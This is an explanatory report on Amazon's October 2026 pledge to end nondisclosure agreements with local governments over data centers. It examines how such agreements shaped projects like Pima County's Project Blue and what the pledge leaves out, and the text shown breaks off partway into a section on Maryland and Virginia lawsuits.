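# Amazon's End to Nondisclosure Agreements with Local Governments over Data Centers

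## How a data center is approved and where confidentiality agreements enter

On October 2, 2026, Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, said the company no longer uses nondisclosure agreements with the government agencies it works with on data center projects. WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026) reports that leaders of Richmond County, North Carolina, had signed such agreements with Amazon before the June 2025 announcement of a data center there.

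A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which one or both sides promise not to reveal specified information. Companies routinely sign them with each other. In the data center agreements discussed here, one side is a public body, or someone who works for it, and the other is a company that wants something from it, such as a zoning change, a water supply or a tax break.

A data center is a building or campus that houses the servers that run websites, cloud services and AI systems. Large ones need a lot of electricity. A $3.6 billion campus under construction in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Residents near such sites worry about power bills, water and noise, and many have organized.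 Garman (2026), in *The race our nation can't afford to lose*, counted more than 100 proposals across the country for moratoriums, which temporarily halt permits or applications.

The company that applies for a data center's permits is often not the end user, the company that will run or occupy it. The developer buys the land, seeks the permits and builds, often without naming the end user. Many developers have NDAs with their tenants and cannot identify them even after announcing the project, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. A county may therefore sign an NDA with a developer and have no contract with the technology company behind the project.

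### From site search to vote

The steps vary by state and county, and several run at the same time, but a typical American project goes roughly like this.

A company first looks for a site. *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers*, a guide from the law firm Reed Smith, begins with whether the local zoning ordinance provides for data centers and treats access to power and water as equally basic. The company makes these choices alone and does not have to tell anyone in government about them.

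Then someone calls an economic development office, which recruits employers and may be a state agency, a county department or a semi-independent board. Its staff usually cannot approve a project, but they can suggest land, make introductions at the utilities and say what tax breaks might be available. *Mastering Data Center Development*, from the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, stresses starting these talks early. Bisnow reports that companies typically ask officials to sign an NDA at this stage, while the companies are still considering land and discussing zoning, infrastructure and incentives, and before they submit any formal application.

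Next the company secures land. It commonly uses an option, a contract that gives it the right to buy later at an agreed price, so that it does not own the farmland if the project fails. Landowners decide whether to sell, and they may be asked to sign an NDA too. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News report, describes a visit in March 2025 to Timothy Grosser, a farmer and doctor in Mason County, Kentucky. A man who would not give his name offered Grosser $10 million for 250 acres and presented an NDA, which Grosser refused to sign. Of the 20 residents who received offers, 18 signed contracts to sell if the project proceeds. The county's industrial development authority administers those deals. Local officials did not say publicly that the county was a candidate for a data center until a meeting five months after Grosser's refusal.

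Talks with the utilities take the longest. The electric utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the new load, then negotiates a service agreement. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from the contractors' trade association, estimates that the studies and the construction that follows take 24 to more than 60 months. Utility managers and boards make most of these decisions, sometimes with review by a state regulator. Residents have little formal role. A chart from the Utah Legislature shows that large new power connections in that state generally have no formal public comment process, though water rights have a 20-day protest period.

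Meanwhile, the company negotiates incentives, which are tax reductions, cheap land or public works that a government offers to attract the project. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists property tax abatements, sales tax exemptions and faster approvals, often in exchange for promises about jobs. In *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals*, Garofalo (2025) counted 32 states with incentives for data centers. The brief comes from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against such deals. State legislatures write the statewide exemptions, while a council, county board or development board generally has to vote on a local abatement.

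The application comes after much of this. Planning staff first check what the zoning permits. If it permits a data center "by right", staff can often approve the plans without a vote by elected officials. Otherwise the applicant needs a conditional or special use permit, or a rezoning, in which the local government votes to change what may be built on the land. Usually a planning commission reviews the request and recommends a decision, and the council or county board decides after a public hearing. The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, another 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan and 6 to 9 for the detailed site plan.

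A development agreement often accompanies or follows the vote. This contract settles terms such as who pays for roads and pipes and what the company owes the community. It matters because promises made at a hearing may not be binding. *Data Centers* (2026), a guide from North Dakota State University's extension service, advises communities to ask which of a company's commitments are enforceable and which are "aspirational".

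Residents normally get their first formal notice with the application or the hearing, and by then the company may have been talking to officials for a year or more. In Rapides Parish, for example, members of the state's economic development agency signed NDAs with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024. The local board that negotiated the deal signed an NDA in January 2026 and approved the deal on April 23, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state issued a press release in May, and residents questioned the board and the company at a town hall in June. Shannon McManus, a resident who livestreamed the meeting, said in an interview that he and others began hearing rumors in late 2025, according to Michigan Public. He said that when they asked about the rumors, they either got no answer or were told the details were confidential.

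### Who signs and what they promise

Almost anyone involved in approving a data center may sign an NDA. In Rapides Parish the signers included at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the development board. Elsewhere the signers are more often staff. When the developer Oppidan emailed North Mankato, Minnesota, to ask whether the city would sign an NDA, the city agreed within five minutes, the Minnesota Star Tribune found. The community development director signed, and from then on nobody in the city government could talk publicly about much of the plan. In Farmington, another Minnesota city, the newspaper reported that the planning manager, the public works director and the economic development coordinator were among those who signed with the developer Tract. These staff would ordinarily answer residents' questions about a building project.

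The agreements keep key details from officials who decline to sign, Garofalo writes, even when those officials will have to vote on the project. John Estill, the Mason County attorney, told Kainz that county leaders would rather not have an NDA but that signing was the only way to stay informed.

The agreements are best known for hiding the identity of the end user. They also commonly cover how much power and water the site will need, which is harder to justify keeping secret when a public utility has to supply them. The NDAs that NBC News obtained can last for years after the first proposal. Many require the local government to withhold records as far as the law allows, and to warn the company of any request for them so that it has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure".

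### Code names, shell companies and closed sessions

Officials replace the end user's name with a code name in public papers, because an NDA would do little good if the meeting agenda named the company. The Rapides Parish contracts referred to "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", and the proposal in Saint Charles, Missouri, was called "Project Cumulus".

A larger company can also keep its name out of land deeds and permit files by buying land or filing papers through a shell company, which has little business of its own. Spark Innovations LLC registered the Saint Charles proposal. In Farmington, the development director signed an NDA in 2021 with Amber Kestral LLC, and a company of the same name later turned out to be behind a Meta data center in nearby Rosemount.

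Residents who want to know what these labels conceal can use their state's public-records law, which lets anyone request government documents, subject to listed exemptions. A private contract cannot by itself override such a law, but the exemptions are often broad enough to keep the records secret anyway. Kentucky exempts records about a business's prospective location if nobody has yet publicly disclosed its interest in the site. Officials cited that exemption when they denied requests from both a Mason County resident and NBC News. In Virginia, a resident who asked about "Project Flash" received a confidentiality agreement with every name blacked out except that of the county's economic development director, according to News From The States.

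Trade secrets are another common ground for refusal. After the Western Virginia Water Authority agreed to supply a Google site in Botetourt County, a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler, asked for the contracts. The authority blacked out the amount of water, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). It released the figures only after months and thousands of dollars in legal bills, the Virginia Coalition for Open Government noted. Even a successful records request can therefore come through only after officials have voted.

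State open-meetings laws also let public bodies exclude the public from parts of a meeting, called closed sessions, often to discuss a business that has not yet announced its plans. *Piercing Amazon's Veil of Secrecy*, from the critic's newsletter Boondoggle, describes officials in Frederick County, Maryland, hearing Amazon's pitch in a closed session. Its account draws partly on local press reports. Public bodies can hold closed sessions without an NDA, and officials who have signed nothing may still be unable or unwilling to talk afterward.

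### Google's early agreements

Confidentiality agreements for data centers predate the AI boom. The Los Angeles Times, in *Google reaped millions in tax breaks* (2019), reprinted a Washington Post investigation of Google's deals from 2006 to 2018. The clearest case is Midlothian, Texas, a city near Dallas. Google's representatives approached the city in 2016 under a code name and asked officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before telling them which company was involved. The officials found out about a year later. In May 2018, on the first day officials spoke publicly about the plan, the city approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a company called Sharka, which had incorporated four months earlier. Officials named Google two months later, after the project had received formal approval. A second company, Jet Stream LLC, had handled the land purchase, according to 9to5Google's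 *Google criticized for ‘extensive’ use of NDAs with cities*.

In Lenoir, North Carolina, where Google announced a data center in 2007, the city agreed to treat the project's energy use, water use, number of workers and investment size as trade secrets. Google said competitors could infer details of its technology from the water and energy figures. At a public hearing that the law required before the council voted, the city attorney told council members not to answer questions about the project.

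The records came from the Partnership for Working Families, an advocacy group that was suing San Jose over the city's agreements with Google. It sent records requests to the localities of nine data centers and to seven cities with Google offices. Officials in eight of the cities had signed NDAs. Six of the data center localities replied, and in five of those Google had negotiated through shell companies. The records are good evidence of how Google worked but provide little evidence about the rest of the industry.

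### How common the practice was

In an October 2025 review for NBC News, Kainz found that in most of the more than 30 data center proposals examined, across 14 states, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials, from different counties, said their NDAs prevented them from telling constituents what they knew. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the developer Vantage either declined to answer questions about NDAs or did not respond.

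The review cannot give a national rate. Kainz published neither a list of the proposals nor the exact share, and did not explain how NBC News chose them. Proposals that reach a national newsroom are probably ones that residents already oppose, and secrecy is one of their objections, so the sample may well overrepresent proposals with NDAs.

A Virginia study has a firmer method. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. They found at least one NDA in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Michigan Public misreports the figure as 25 of 31 projects, and Bisnow as 25 of 31 officials. The study counted a locality if it had even one NDA, so it does not show that four in five Virginia projects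 had one. Bonds thinks the count is low because a government may not consider an NDA a public record it must release.

Both pieces of evidence fit the industry's own account. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), written for data center operators, calls the agreements "common practice" in the early stages of large projects. But they were never universal. In West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, parish president Kenny Havard chose not to use NDAs for a $10 billion data center. The parish posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on its website.

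## What Amazon announced in October 2026 and what the pledge leaves out

Amazon stated its change of policy in one sentence of a post that was 3,000 words long, according to Taipei Times' *Amazon makes vow to data center towns* (2026). "We no longer use nondisclosure agreements with the government agencies we work with on ..." Garman wrote on October 2. By saying "no longer", Amazon admits that it had used them, as noted in *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a site that checks companies' public promises against later records.

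The sentence gives no date for when the practice stopped. Earlier in 2026, at a legislative hearing in Ohio, representatives of Amazon, Google and Meta declined to match a wider pledge by Microsoft and told lawmakers that they still needed NDAs to develop sites, Bisnow reported. Amazon's position therefore changed between that hearing and October 2.

Inside the Suits interprets the pledge as covering every new site from October 2 onward. That seems fair, since Amazon made the pledge part of what it calls its Data Center Commitment. But Garman also used the present tense, so his sentence, read strictly, describes only what Amazon does now and doesn't commit it to doing the same next year.

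Garman spent most of the post arguing against slowing construction. He compared data centers to the interstate highways and warned that the United States could fall irreparably behind other countries in AI if the more than 100 moratoriums under consideration were adopted. He attributed part of the opposition to misinformation, some of it reportedly spread by foreign governments. Ending NDAs is consistent with that concern, since an official who has signed one may be unable to correct a false rumor. Amazon also faced growing political pressure. Members of Congress had sent letters about data center agreements days earlier, the midterm elections were a month away, and about 6 in 10 Americans supported limiting the number of new data centers, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash*, an Associated Press report.

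Most of the headlines were about money. *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that Amazon will spend more than $1 billion over five years in places that host its data centers. The program, called Built Together, will fund free community college, training in the trades and home energy-efficiency upgrades. That averages about $200 million a year. Amazon says it spent more than $1 billion in such communities over the previous three years, or about $330 million a year, so the new program may not increase the pace of spending, although the two totals may not count the same things. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital expenditures in 2026 alone.

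### Agreements already signed

Amazon reportedly does not plan to revisit its existing agreements and says most of them lapse once a project is public. The day after the post, Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) noted that Amazon had not said whether it had released any agency from an existing agreement.

Amazon may be able to release an agency from a nondisclosure agreement just by sending a letter. Its 2023 agreement with Pima County, Arizona, for example, let the county reveal the talks if Amazon Web Services gave written consent.

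Richmond County, North Carolina, is a useful test of what the policy does for a place that has already signed a nondisclosure agreement. WSOC TV reported that county leaders signed before Governor Josh Stein announced the project in June 2025 as a $10 billion technology campus. Amazon promised at least 500 jobs, according to Fox Business' *Amazon to invest $10B in North Carolina for AI data centers*.

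The new policy gives the Richmond County leaders no new freedom to speak. If their agreements lapsed when the project was announced, as Amazon says most do, they had already been free to talk for about 16 months when Garman wrote his post. If the agreements continued past the announcement, perhaps because they had a fixed term or covered technical details that Amazon never released, Amazon's reported position leaves them in force. The policy would have helped the leaders before June 2025, when they knew about a $10 billion proposal and had promised not to discuss it.

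The existing agreements that matter most are therefore those for unannounced projects. If a county signed an agreement with Amazon in August 2026 and is still negotiating, its officials must apparently stay quiet until the project becomes public, and Amazon has a large say in when that happens. Residents cannot easily find out whether they live in such a county. By the time an announcement ends the agreement, Amazon may have secured the land and settled much of the power supply and the tax breaks.

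Amazon's assurance covers only "most" agreements, and some data center NDAs can last for years. It is also unclear what makes a project "public", since a project can be public while the end user's name remains secret.

### Consultants, developers and other signers

Amazon does not always deal with a county in its own name. In Wharton County, Texas, where it is preparing a 3,000-acre site for a $10 billion campus called Project Eagle, county officials signed an NDA with VisionFirst Advisors, a consulting firm that has worked with Amazon on past projects. The site is near Boling, a town of fewer than 400 people about 60 miles southwest of Houston. CRE Daily's *Amazon’s $10B Houston Data Center Project Hits Snags* reports this, citing the Houston Chronicle for the agreement. Amazon still needs more county permits before it can build, so the NDA covers a project on which the county still has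 decisions to make.

Garman's statement covers an agreement like this only if Amazon can "use" an NDA without signing it. If using one means signing it, Amazon can say it has no NDA with Wharton County, even though officials there remain bound to VisionFirst. If benefiting from one also counts, Amazon would have to tell its consultants to stop asking for them. WIRED asked Amazon about contractors, and the company did not answer. The answer matters well beyond Texas, because a consultant is often the first to approach a county, and an NDA signed then can cover everything that follows.

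Some developers build data centers that a technology company will lease, and Amazon might or might not count such a building among "our projects". Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reported in November that developers want to keep potential tenants' identities, financing terms and engineering designs confidential. A growing number of developers want the practice to end, according to Bisnow, but NDAs with tenants still bind many of them.

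Those private contracts fall outside Amazon's pledge, which covers only agreements with government agencies. Amazon could keep the pledge and still forbid a developer to name it. County officials would then not be bound to secrecy, but they still would not know who the end user was.

It is also unclear which other signers the phrase "government agencies" covers. It plainly covers a county planning department, but it is less clear whether it covers a nonprofit development corporation that recruits employers for a county, or a state senator who signs as an individual. It does not cover an investor-owned electric utility, although the utility negotiates the power supply, or a farmer who receives an offer for land.

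Sometimes the government wants the NDA. Louisiana Economic Development, the state's development agency, has no plans to scale back its use of NDAs in negotiating major industrial projects, according to *Despite criticism, LED plans to continue using NDAs* (Lowe, 2026). For Garman's statement to stay true in Louisiana, Amazon would have to turn down an NDA that the state asked for.

### Permission to speak and a duty to disclose

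Without an NDA, a county commissioner can tell residents what Amazon has told the county. But the commissioner can only pass on what Amazon has chosen to share, and the pledge's sentence on NDAs does not require Amazon to share anything. Amazon can still use a code name or buy land through a shell company. It could also keep its identity from officials, as Google did in Midlothian, Texas. A company that no longer asks for NDAs might tell officials less at the start.

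Amazon separately promised to report its energy use, water use and share of carbon-free power every year, and Inside the Suits expects the first figures by October 2027. Those figures will often come too late for a county deciding on a rezoning now. They also cover data centers that are already running, while a county deciding on a new one needs a forecast for that site.

The reports' usefulness will depend on whether Amazon breaks the figures down by site. The numbers in Garman's post are averages. He wrote that Amazon's average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, equivalent to 42 American households, compared with about 170,000 gallons for a typical data center in the industry. He was responding to the claim, which he called false, that a typical data center uses five million gallons a day. A water authority can't use these averages to determine how much water one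 campus, which may have many buildings, will need in a dry July.

Many states and local governments give data centers tax breaks, although Garman wrote that private industry was paying for the construction boom "without taxpayer money". Residents who want to know how much tax revenue a project will cost them need to see the terms of the offer while their representatives can still change it. Under the new policy, an official who has not signed a nondisclosure agreement may disclose those terms if state law allows it, but Amazon has not promised to publish them.

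Amazon also hosts open houses where it operates, D'Innocenzio reported, and it held an information session about the Richmond County data center. Residents can question the company directly at these events, but Amazon decides when to hold them and what to answer. An open house where Amazon already operates may also come after the important votes.

### Reactions

Ars Technica reported a mixed verdict from the environmental group Stand.Earth. Developpez.com's French account of the announcement, *Amazon veut dépenser un milliard pour apaiser la controverse* (2026), says the group called the initiative damage control and complained of a lack of transparency. The group also pointed to the environmental harm from a huge gas-fired power plant. Most of this criticism concerns pollution and the size of the spending, which ending NDAs would not address. The complaint about transparency is relevant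 to the pledge, since letting officials talk freely is a poor substitute for the company publishing its plans.

According to the French account, Amazon also attributed the criticism to foreign disinformation campaigns. Garman's claim was narrower. He cited "widespread reports" that other countries were seeding misinformation about data centers, and conceded there were "clearly areas" where the technology and energy industries could do better.

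News coverage generally treated the post as a response to public anger. *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune report, focused on the college and energy programs. Inside the Suits paid closer attention to the sentence on NDAs and listed it as a commitment to check.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

The NDA pledge gives counties no right they could enforce in court. Garman made it in a company blog post, and no local government is a party to it. Amazon could go back to using NDAs by changing its policy. Doing so would risk embarrassment, which may matter while the company is trying to win over towns that could block its projects. A county attorney can also quote Garman if an Amazon representative asks the county to sign an NDA.

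The same announcement included promises about electricity. On October 27, Amazon published a state-by-state page with a guarantee to pay Indiana Michigan Power, a utility, for at least 80 percent of its projected demand, whether or not it uses the capacity. Inside the Suits checked this against the utility's tariff, the schedule of rates and terms that state regulators oversee. The tariff already imposes an 80 percent minimum on every customer that needs 70 megawatts or more at one site, regardless of any public pledge. It also requires a contract of at least 12 years and an exit fee for large cuts in capacity.

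No comparable rule enforces the pledge's sentence on NDAs unless a state has passed one. Outsiders can at most show that Amazon broke it. *Inside the Suits* argues that an NDA between a county and a developer, dated after October 2, would prove a breach, because the county would have created a public record by signing.

That test is weak because someone first has to suspect that an agreement exists and ask for it. The government may then refuse, or black out the company's name, as happened with "Project Flash" in Virginia. A redacted agreement would prove that a county had signed with someone, but not that it had signed with Amazon. If the agreement named a consultant instead, as in Wharton County, Amazon could argue that it had kept its pledge.

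Inside the Suits' log shows no further statement from Amazon on NDAs through October 30, and the October 27 additions it describes concern electricity costs. In November, Amazon joined Microsoft and Google in promising greater transparency after an Atlanta television station found NDAs between technology companies and Georgia governments (WSB-TV, *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center*, 2026). In December, *'We are part of a community'* (Moore, 2026) reported more on Amazon's plans to invest in communities and reduce its environmental impact.

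## Pima County, Arizona: the terms of an Amazon agreement

Amazon's 2023 agreement with Pima County, Arizona, is public, so readers can see what the company asked a local government to promise. It concerned Project Blue, the code name for a data center campus on 290 acres of county-owned land southeast of Tucson. The site could hold as many as 10 data centers, and the county's press release *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) put the total investment at more than $3.6 billion. The developer, Beale Infrastructure of San Francisco, planned to build the campus for an end user it did not name.

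The county signed the agreement on March 1, 2023. Its board of supervisors, the five elected officials who govern the county, voted to sell the land on June 17, 2025. By then county staff had kept Amazon's role secret for more than 27 months.

### The clauses

The agreement defined confidential information very broadly. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the definition covered "all nonpublic information relating to the company involved" and anything the county should reasonably have understood to be confidential, even if it wasn't marked as such. It also expressly included the existence of the talks, so a county planner could have breached the agreement just by telling a resident that Amazon was interested in land near the fairgrounds.

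The county could share this information only if Amazon consented in writing or the law required it.

In another clause, the county promised not to tell its own personnel that Amazon was the end user unless legally required to, according to AZ Luminaria, the Tucson news site that obtained the document. Staff could end up reviewing the project's effects on water or air without knowing which company's record to look up. The agreement names Amazon Web Services at the top, but its body refers only to an "undisclosed counterparty, as a potential buyer or tenant".

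The secrecy was to last until March 1, 2028, five years after signing, or until the project was complete, whichever came first. At the time of the vote, the county expected the first building to open in 2027 and the whole campus to be finished in 2029. On that schedule, the agreement could have covered the rezoning, the land sale, most of the construction and the first months of operation. Five years was the longest term that county policy allowed for NDAs in 2025.

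Amazon says most of its agreements lapse when a project becomes public, but this one would not have. It covered only nonpublic information, so officials could have named Amazon after an announcement, though they would still have had to keep quiet about any details Amazon withheld.

Arizona's public-records law still applied. If someone requested confidential records, the county could release whatever the law required, but it had to give Amazon 10 days' notice first. Amazon could use that time to ask a court for a protective order barring the release. This clause was milder than the others because it gave the county no new grounds for refusing a request.

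But the exception was of little use at first because the public knew little or nothing about Project Blue until a few details came out in late spring 2025, more than two years after the county signed the agreement.

In June 2024 the county signed a second NDA, this one with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company that the Star describes as one of the project's financial backers. It covered cost and real estate data, drawings, methods and "know-how", among many other things. Carmine DeBonis Jr., the deputy county administrator, said it would last 18 months and that either side could extend it. It was therefore still in force when the supervisors voted, and officials would have remained bound by it even if Amazon had released the county from the 2023 agreement.

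### Who signed and who knew

Terri Spencer, then the county's procurement director, signed the 2023 agreement. She did not need the supervisors' approval because the board had delegated the power to sign NDAs and other contracts to the procurement office, according to AZ Luminaria (2025). Spencer retired in January 2025, five months before the vote.

Matt Heinz, a supervisor who supports Project Blue, said he was bound by an NDA he had not known existed. He doubted that this was legal and suggested a court might have to decide whether an agreement can bind elected officials who never signed it. Rex Scott, the board's chair in 2025 and also a supporter, told the Arizona Daily Star that the board had never received any communication naming the end user, although a one-page 2023 memo in the county's files named it.

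The local chamber of commerce had its own NDA with the prospective operator, whose name the elected supervisors had not been told. On July 1, 2025, the chamber's treasurer, Fletcher McCusker, warned the supervisors that the operator would "walk" if anyone disclosed its name before the county and city had granted every approval.

Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site and supply it with water. Barbra Coffee, Tucson's director of economic initiatives, signed an NDA for the city. Mayor Regina Romero met the project's leaders in 2023 to promote the region, but said she did not know that they were planning a data center or that Amazon would run it.

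City council members disagreed about whether Coffee's signature bound them. Nikki Lee, whose ward would have included the site, was told the agreement applied to the whole city organization. She received a briefing in May 2025 and could not share what she learned until July. Rocque Perez, another member, said he was not under an NDA. He still didn't know who the end user was, which he said limited what he could "confidently consider and comment on".

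### What supervisors and residents heard before the vote

The supervisors knew the main financial terms. Beale would pay $20.8 million, the appraised market value, for the land and employ at least 75 people full time at an average salary of $75,000. The county could buy the land back if Beale failed to meet its obligations, and could fine it for missing the employment target. Officials also expected about $250 million in taxes and fees for local governments over 10 years.

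In a June 10 memo to the board, County Administrator Jan Lesher wrote that the developer would use only reclaimed water in its industrial systems and would replace all the water it consumed. At the June 17 meeting, the board heard a presentation with promises of 180 jobs, lower electricity costs for Tucson-area customers and, eventually, a campus running entirely on renewable energy.

Neither the supervisors nor the residents learned who would operate it. DeBonis said only that Beale would not be the operator and that the name would come later. Heinz, Scott and Steve Christy voted for the sale, and Jennifer Allen and Andrés Cano voted against it.

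Much of the information on water and power did not reach residents until July, when Tucson officials released a 47-page draft development agreement. By then, the county had already approved the rezoning and the sale. Allen put the demand at 1.3 gigawatts of electricity and nearly 2 million gallons of water a day. That is more than four times as much power as the first phase of the campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana.

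The NDAs may not have been the only reason information did not reach the board. In September 2026, Cano said his office had heard that some county staff were encouraged not to share technical input on Project Blue, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Pima County Widens Post-Project Blue Scrutiny to Big Water and Power Users* (2026). Lesher replied that her administration took the criticism "quite seriously" and that staff should never be afraid to speak to the board.

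The supervisors would probably have voted the same way if they had known about Amazon. After the name came out, Scott said he had no second thoughts and would cast the same vote again, though he added that all five supervisors wished they had had more information. Heinz also continued to support the project. If either had changed sides, the sale would have failed. But if residents had known the name before the vote, they might have looked into how Amazon had treated other towns and questioned their supervisors about it.

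### How reporters identified Amazon

On July 7, 2025, three weeks after the vote, AZ Luminaria asked the county for emails and memos that contained terms such as "Project Blue" and "Data Center". Lesher sent AZ Luminaria reporter John Washington records that included the 2023 memo, titled "Project Profile: Project Blue", which identified the company as Amazon Web Services. The site published the name later that month.

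Lesher said the county should have blacked out the name. A county spokesman, Mark Evans, said she had been trying to answer Washington's questions and had not realized what the email contained. Evans thought the release might have violated an NDA. Heinz called it a technical violation and said the county attorney's office had told him that such a disclosure could make the county liable.

The risk of a lawsuit seems to have kept officials quiet even after the company's name was in the news. Christy said he wanted to talk but that lawyers had strongly advised county officials not to comment. Scott said he could not confirm the report. Allen, who opposed both the project and the secrecy, said she had been trying to respect the NDA as a legally binding document.

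AZ Luminaria then obtained the agreement itself through another records request and reported on it on October 1, 2025. The document confirmed that the county had promised to keep Amazon's role secret, but it did not prove that Amazon had decided to build. Amazon said it had no "commitments or agreements in place to develop this project" and had only done its usual research on possible sites. Beale said it was the only company behind Project Blue.

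These statements are compatible with the NDA. A company can sign an NDA to begin talks without committing to anything, and this one described its beneficiary as a "potential" buyer or tenant. But the county had promised to keep quiet about a company that was free to leave at any time. The supervisors approved the sale without knowing which company the county's memo listed as the operator, or that it had made no commitment.

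### The county's new rules

In early September 2025 the supervisors voted 4–1 to restrict NDAs. Scott said the majority consisted of two supporters and two opponents of Project Blue. An NDA with the county now initially lasts 180 days. The board can extend it by 185 days and then by another year, for a maximum of two years (Ferguson, 2026, *Another secret data center*). The county must publicly name the company before any county body votes on its project. According to Heinz, the public must have all the details, including the end user, 90 days before the vote.

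If these limits had applied to Project Blue, the agreement that Spencer signed would have expired in late August 2023 unless the supervisors voted to extend it, which they could not have done without learning that it existed. Even with every extension, it would have ended by March 1, 2025, more than three months before the land-sale vote. The IPI Management agreement would still have been within the two-year limit at the time of the vote, but the 90-day rule would have required the county to disclose the end user by mid-March.

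But the disclosure rule is weak when a developer asks for a rezoning before any technology company has agreed to occupy the building, because there may be no end user to name. Beale could have argued that it had none, since it said it had no agreement with Amazon. The county would have to decide whether a company in serious talks counts as an end user.

Heinz and Allen both welcomed the change, though they disagree about how much secrecy is acceptable. Heinz would allow NDAs during early discussions and end them once a project comes up for government approval. He considers Project Blue good for the community but said the secrecy around it had made officials look either complicit or ignorant. Allen opposes NDAs in government except for price negotiations. She asked why a company's interest in protecting its name should override policymakers' duty to consider the community's long-term interests.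 She still supported the county's policy as a way to limit NDAs.

The 2025 rules applied only to new agreements, because a legal analysis had reportedly found that the county could not amend existing contracts. In early 2025 county staff had signed an NDA for another data center, near the town of Sahuarita, and it remained secret. Some elected officials were frustrated that staff had again bound them without their knowledge. *What is Project Gravel?* (Ferguson, 2026) drew on a records request to report the code name of a proposed data center that county staff had been evaluating for months, on 160 acres just west of Sahuarita.

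On September 8, 2026, the supervisors voted 4–1 to extend the policy to other land development projects, with Christy opposed. Their meeting papers included a draft letter asking companies with older NDAs to accept the new rules. AZ Luminaria reported that the companies would have 30 days to accept, after which the county would treat the agreements of those that had not responded as invalid. A company could challenge this in court, especially given the earlier legal advice. But suing would draw attention to the project it wanted to keep quiet, and the company would still need the county's approval.

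The board also expanded a policy that requires a more thorough county review of projects that use large amounts of water or power. DeBonis said at the September 2026 meeting that no project had yet gone through that review.

The Tucson city council unanimously adopted its own NDA policy, which is looser than the county's. AZ Luminaria noted that city agreements can run for three years, compared with the county's initial 180 days.

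### Tucson's refusal and Amazon's exit

The Tucson City Council voted unanimously on August 6, 2025, not to annex the Project Blue site. The Star reported that the secrecy had helped lead to that vote. Council members also worried about water, and two had said they would vote no whichever company was involved. One of them, Paul Cunningham, also disliked the secrecy. On the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page, officials had acknowledged a "communication void" caused by the early NDA requirements, and they were trying to fill it only weeks before the vote.

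Beale went ahead under county jurisdiction after the refusal because the supervisors had already approved the rezoning and the sale. It switched from water cooling to air cooling, which needs far less water. On December 3, 2025, state utility regulators approved an agreement for Tucson Electric Power to supply the campus, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Vice Chair Myers Confirms TEP Customers Protected from Data Center Cost Shift* (2025). Opponents argued that the county could still refuse to complete the land sale because the contract required annexation. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reported Beale's reply that this condition protected the buyer and that the company had waived it. Heinz said only criminal or fraudulent conduct would justify stopping the sale.

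Amazon appears to have left by then. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star in December 2025 that Amazon had pulled out because its operations were not compatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta to replace it. If they are right, McCusker's warning that the operator would leave if named was at best incomplete. Amazon's name had been public for more than four months, and the sources blamed the cooling system. The secrecy may have contributed to Amazon's departure by adding to the opposition in Tucson that led Beale to give up water cooling.

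Crews have since cleared the land and drilled wells. The first phase could be finished by the end of 2028, according to Beale in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026). The company that owns the wells has state permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year, or roughly 85,000 gallons a day. That is less than a twentieth of the figure Allen cited for the original plan.

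## Frederick County, Maryland, and Orange County, Virginia: agreements disclosed through lawsuits

Pima County gave a reporter Amazon's name within weeks of the request, apparently by accident. Residents' groups in Frederick County, Maryland, and Orange County, Virginia, had to sue for information. Both groups suspected that a data center was the reason for a change in local land-use plans, and both counties withheld most of what the groups requested.

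An NDA cannot by itself make a government record secret, because officials can withhold only what the public-records law or another law exempts. Virginia's statute bars officials from withholding any record "unless specifically made exempt", as the Piedmont Environmental Council (2023), which sued Orange County, pointed out. If a county promises a company more secrecy than the law allows, it has no power to keep that promise, and residents still have a right to the records. Amazon's agreement with Pima County reflected this limit by letting the county release whatever the law required after 10 days' notice.

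An NDA can still affect which records residents see. Many public records exemptions are optional, but officials who sign NDAs often promise to withhold everything the law permits. Some exemptions also depend partly on whether the government promised the company confidentiality, and a signed NDA is good evidence that it did.

### The Sugarloaf Alliance's request

The Sugarloaf Alliance is a nonprofit that works to preserve the area around Sugarloaf Mountain in Frederick County. In February 2020, the county's planning commission announced that it was starting a preservation and zoning plan for the area. In March 2021, planning staff proposed significant changes to the draft without explaining them, according to the Maryland Supreme Court's opinion in *Sugarloaf Alliance, Inc. v. Frederick County, Maryland* (Watts, 2026). The new boundary left out land between the mountain and Interstate 270.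 Rumors spread that officials had discussed the land in a closed session and pledged not to talk about it, according to Envision Frederick County, a local civic group.

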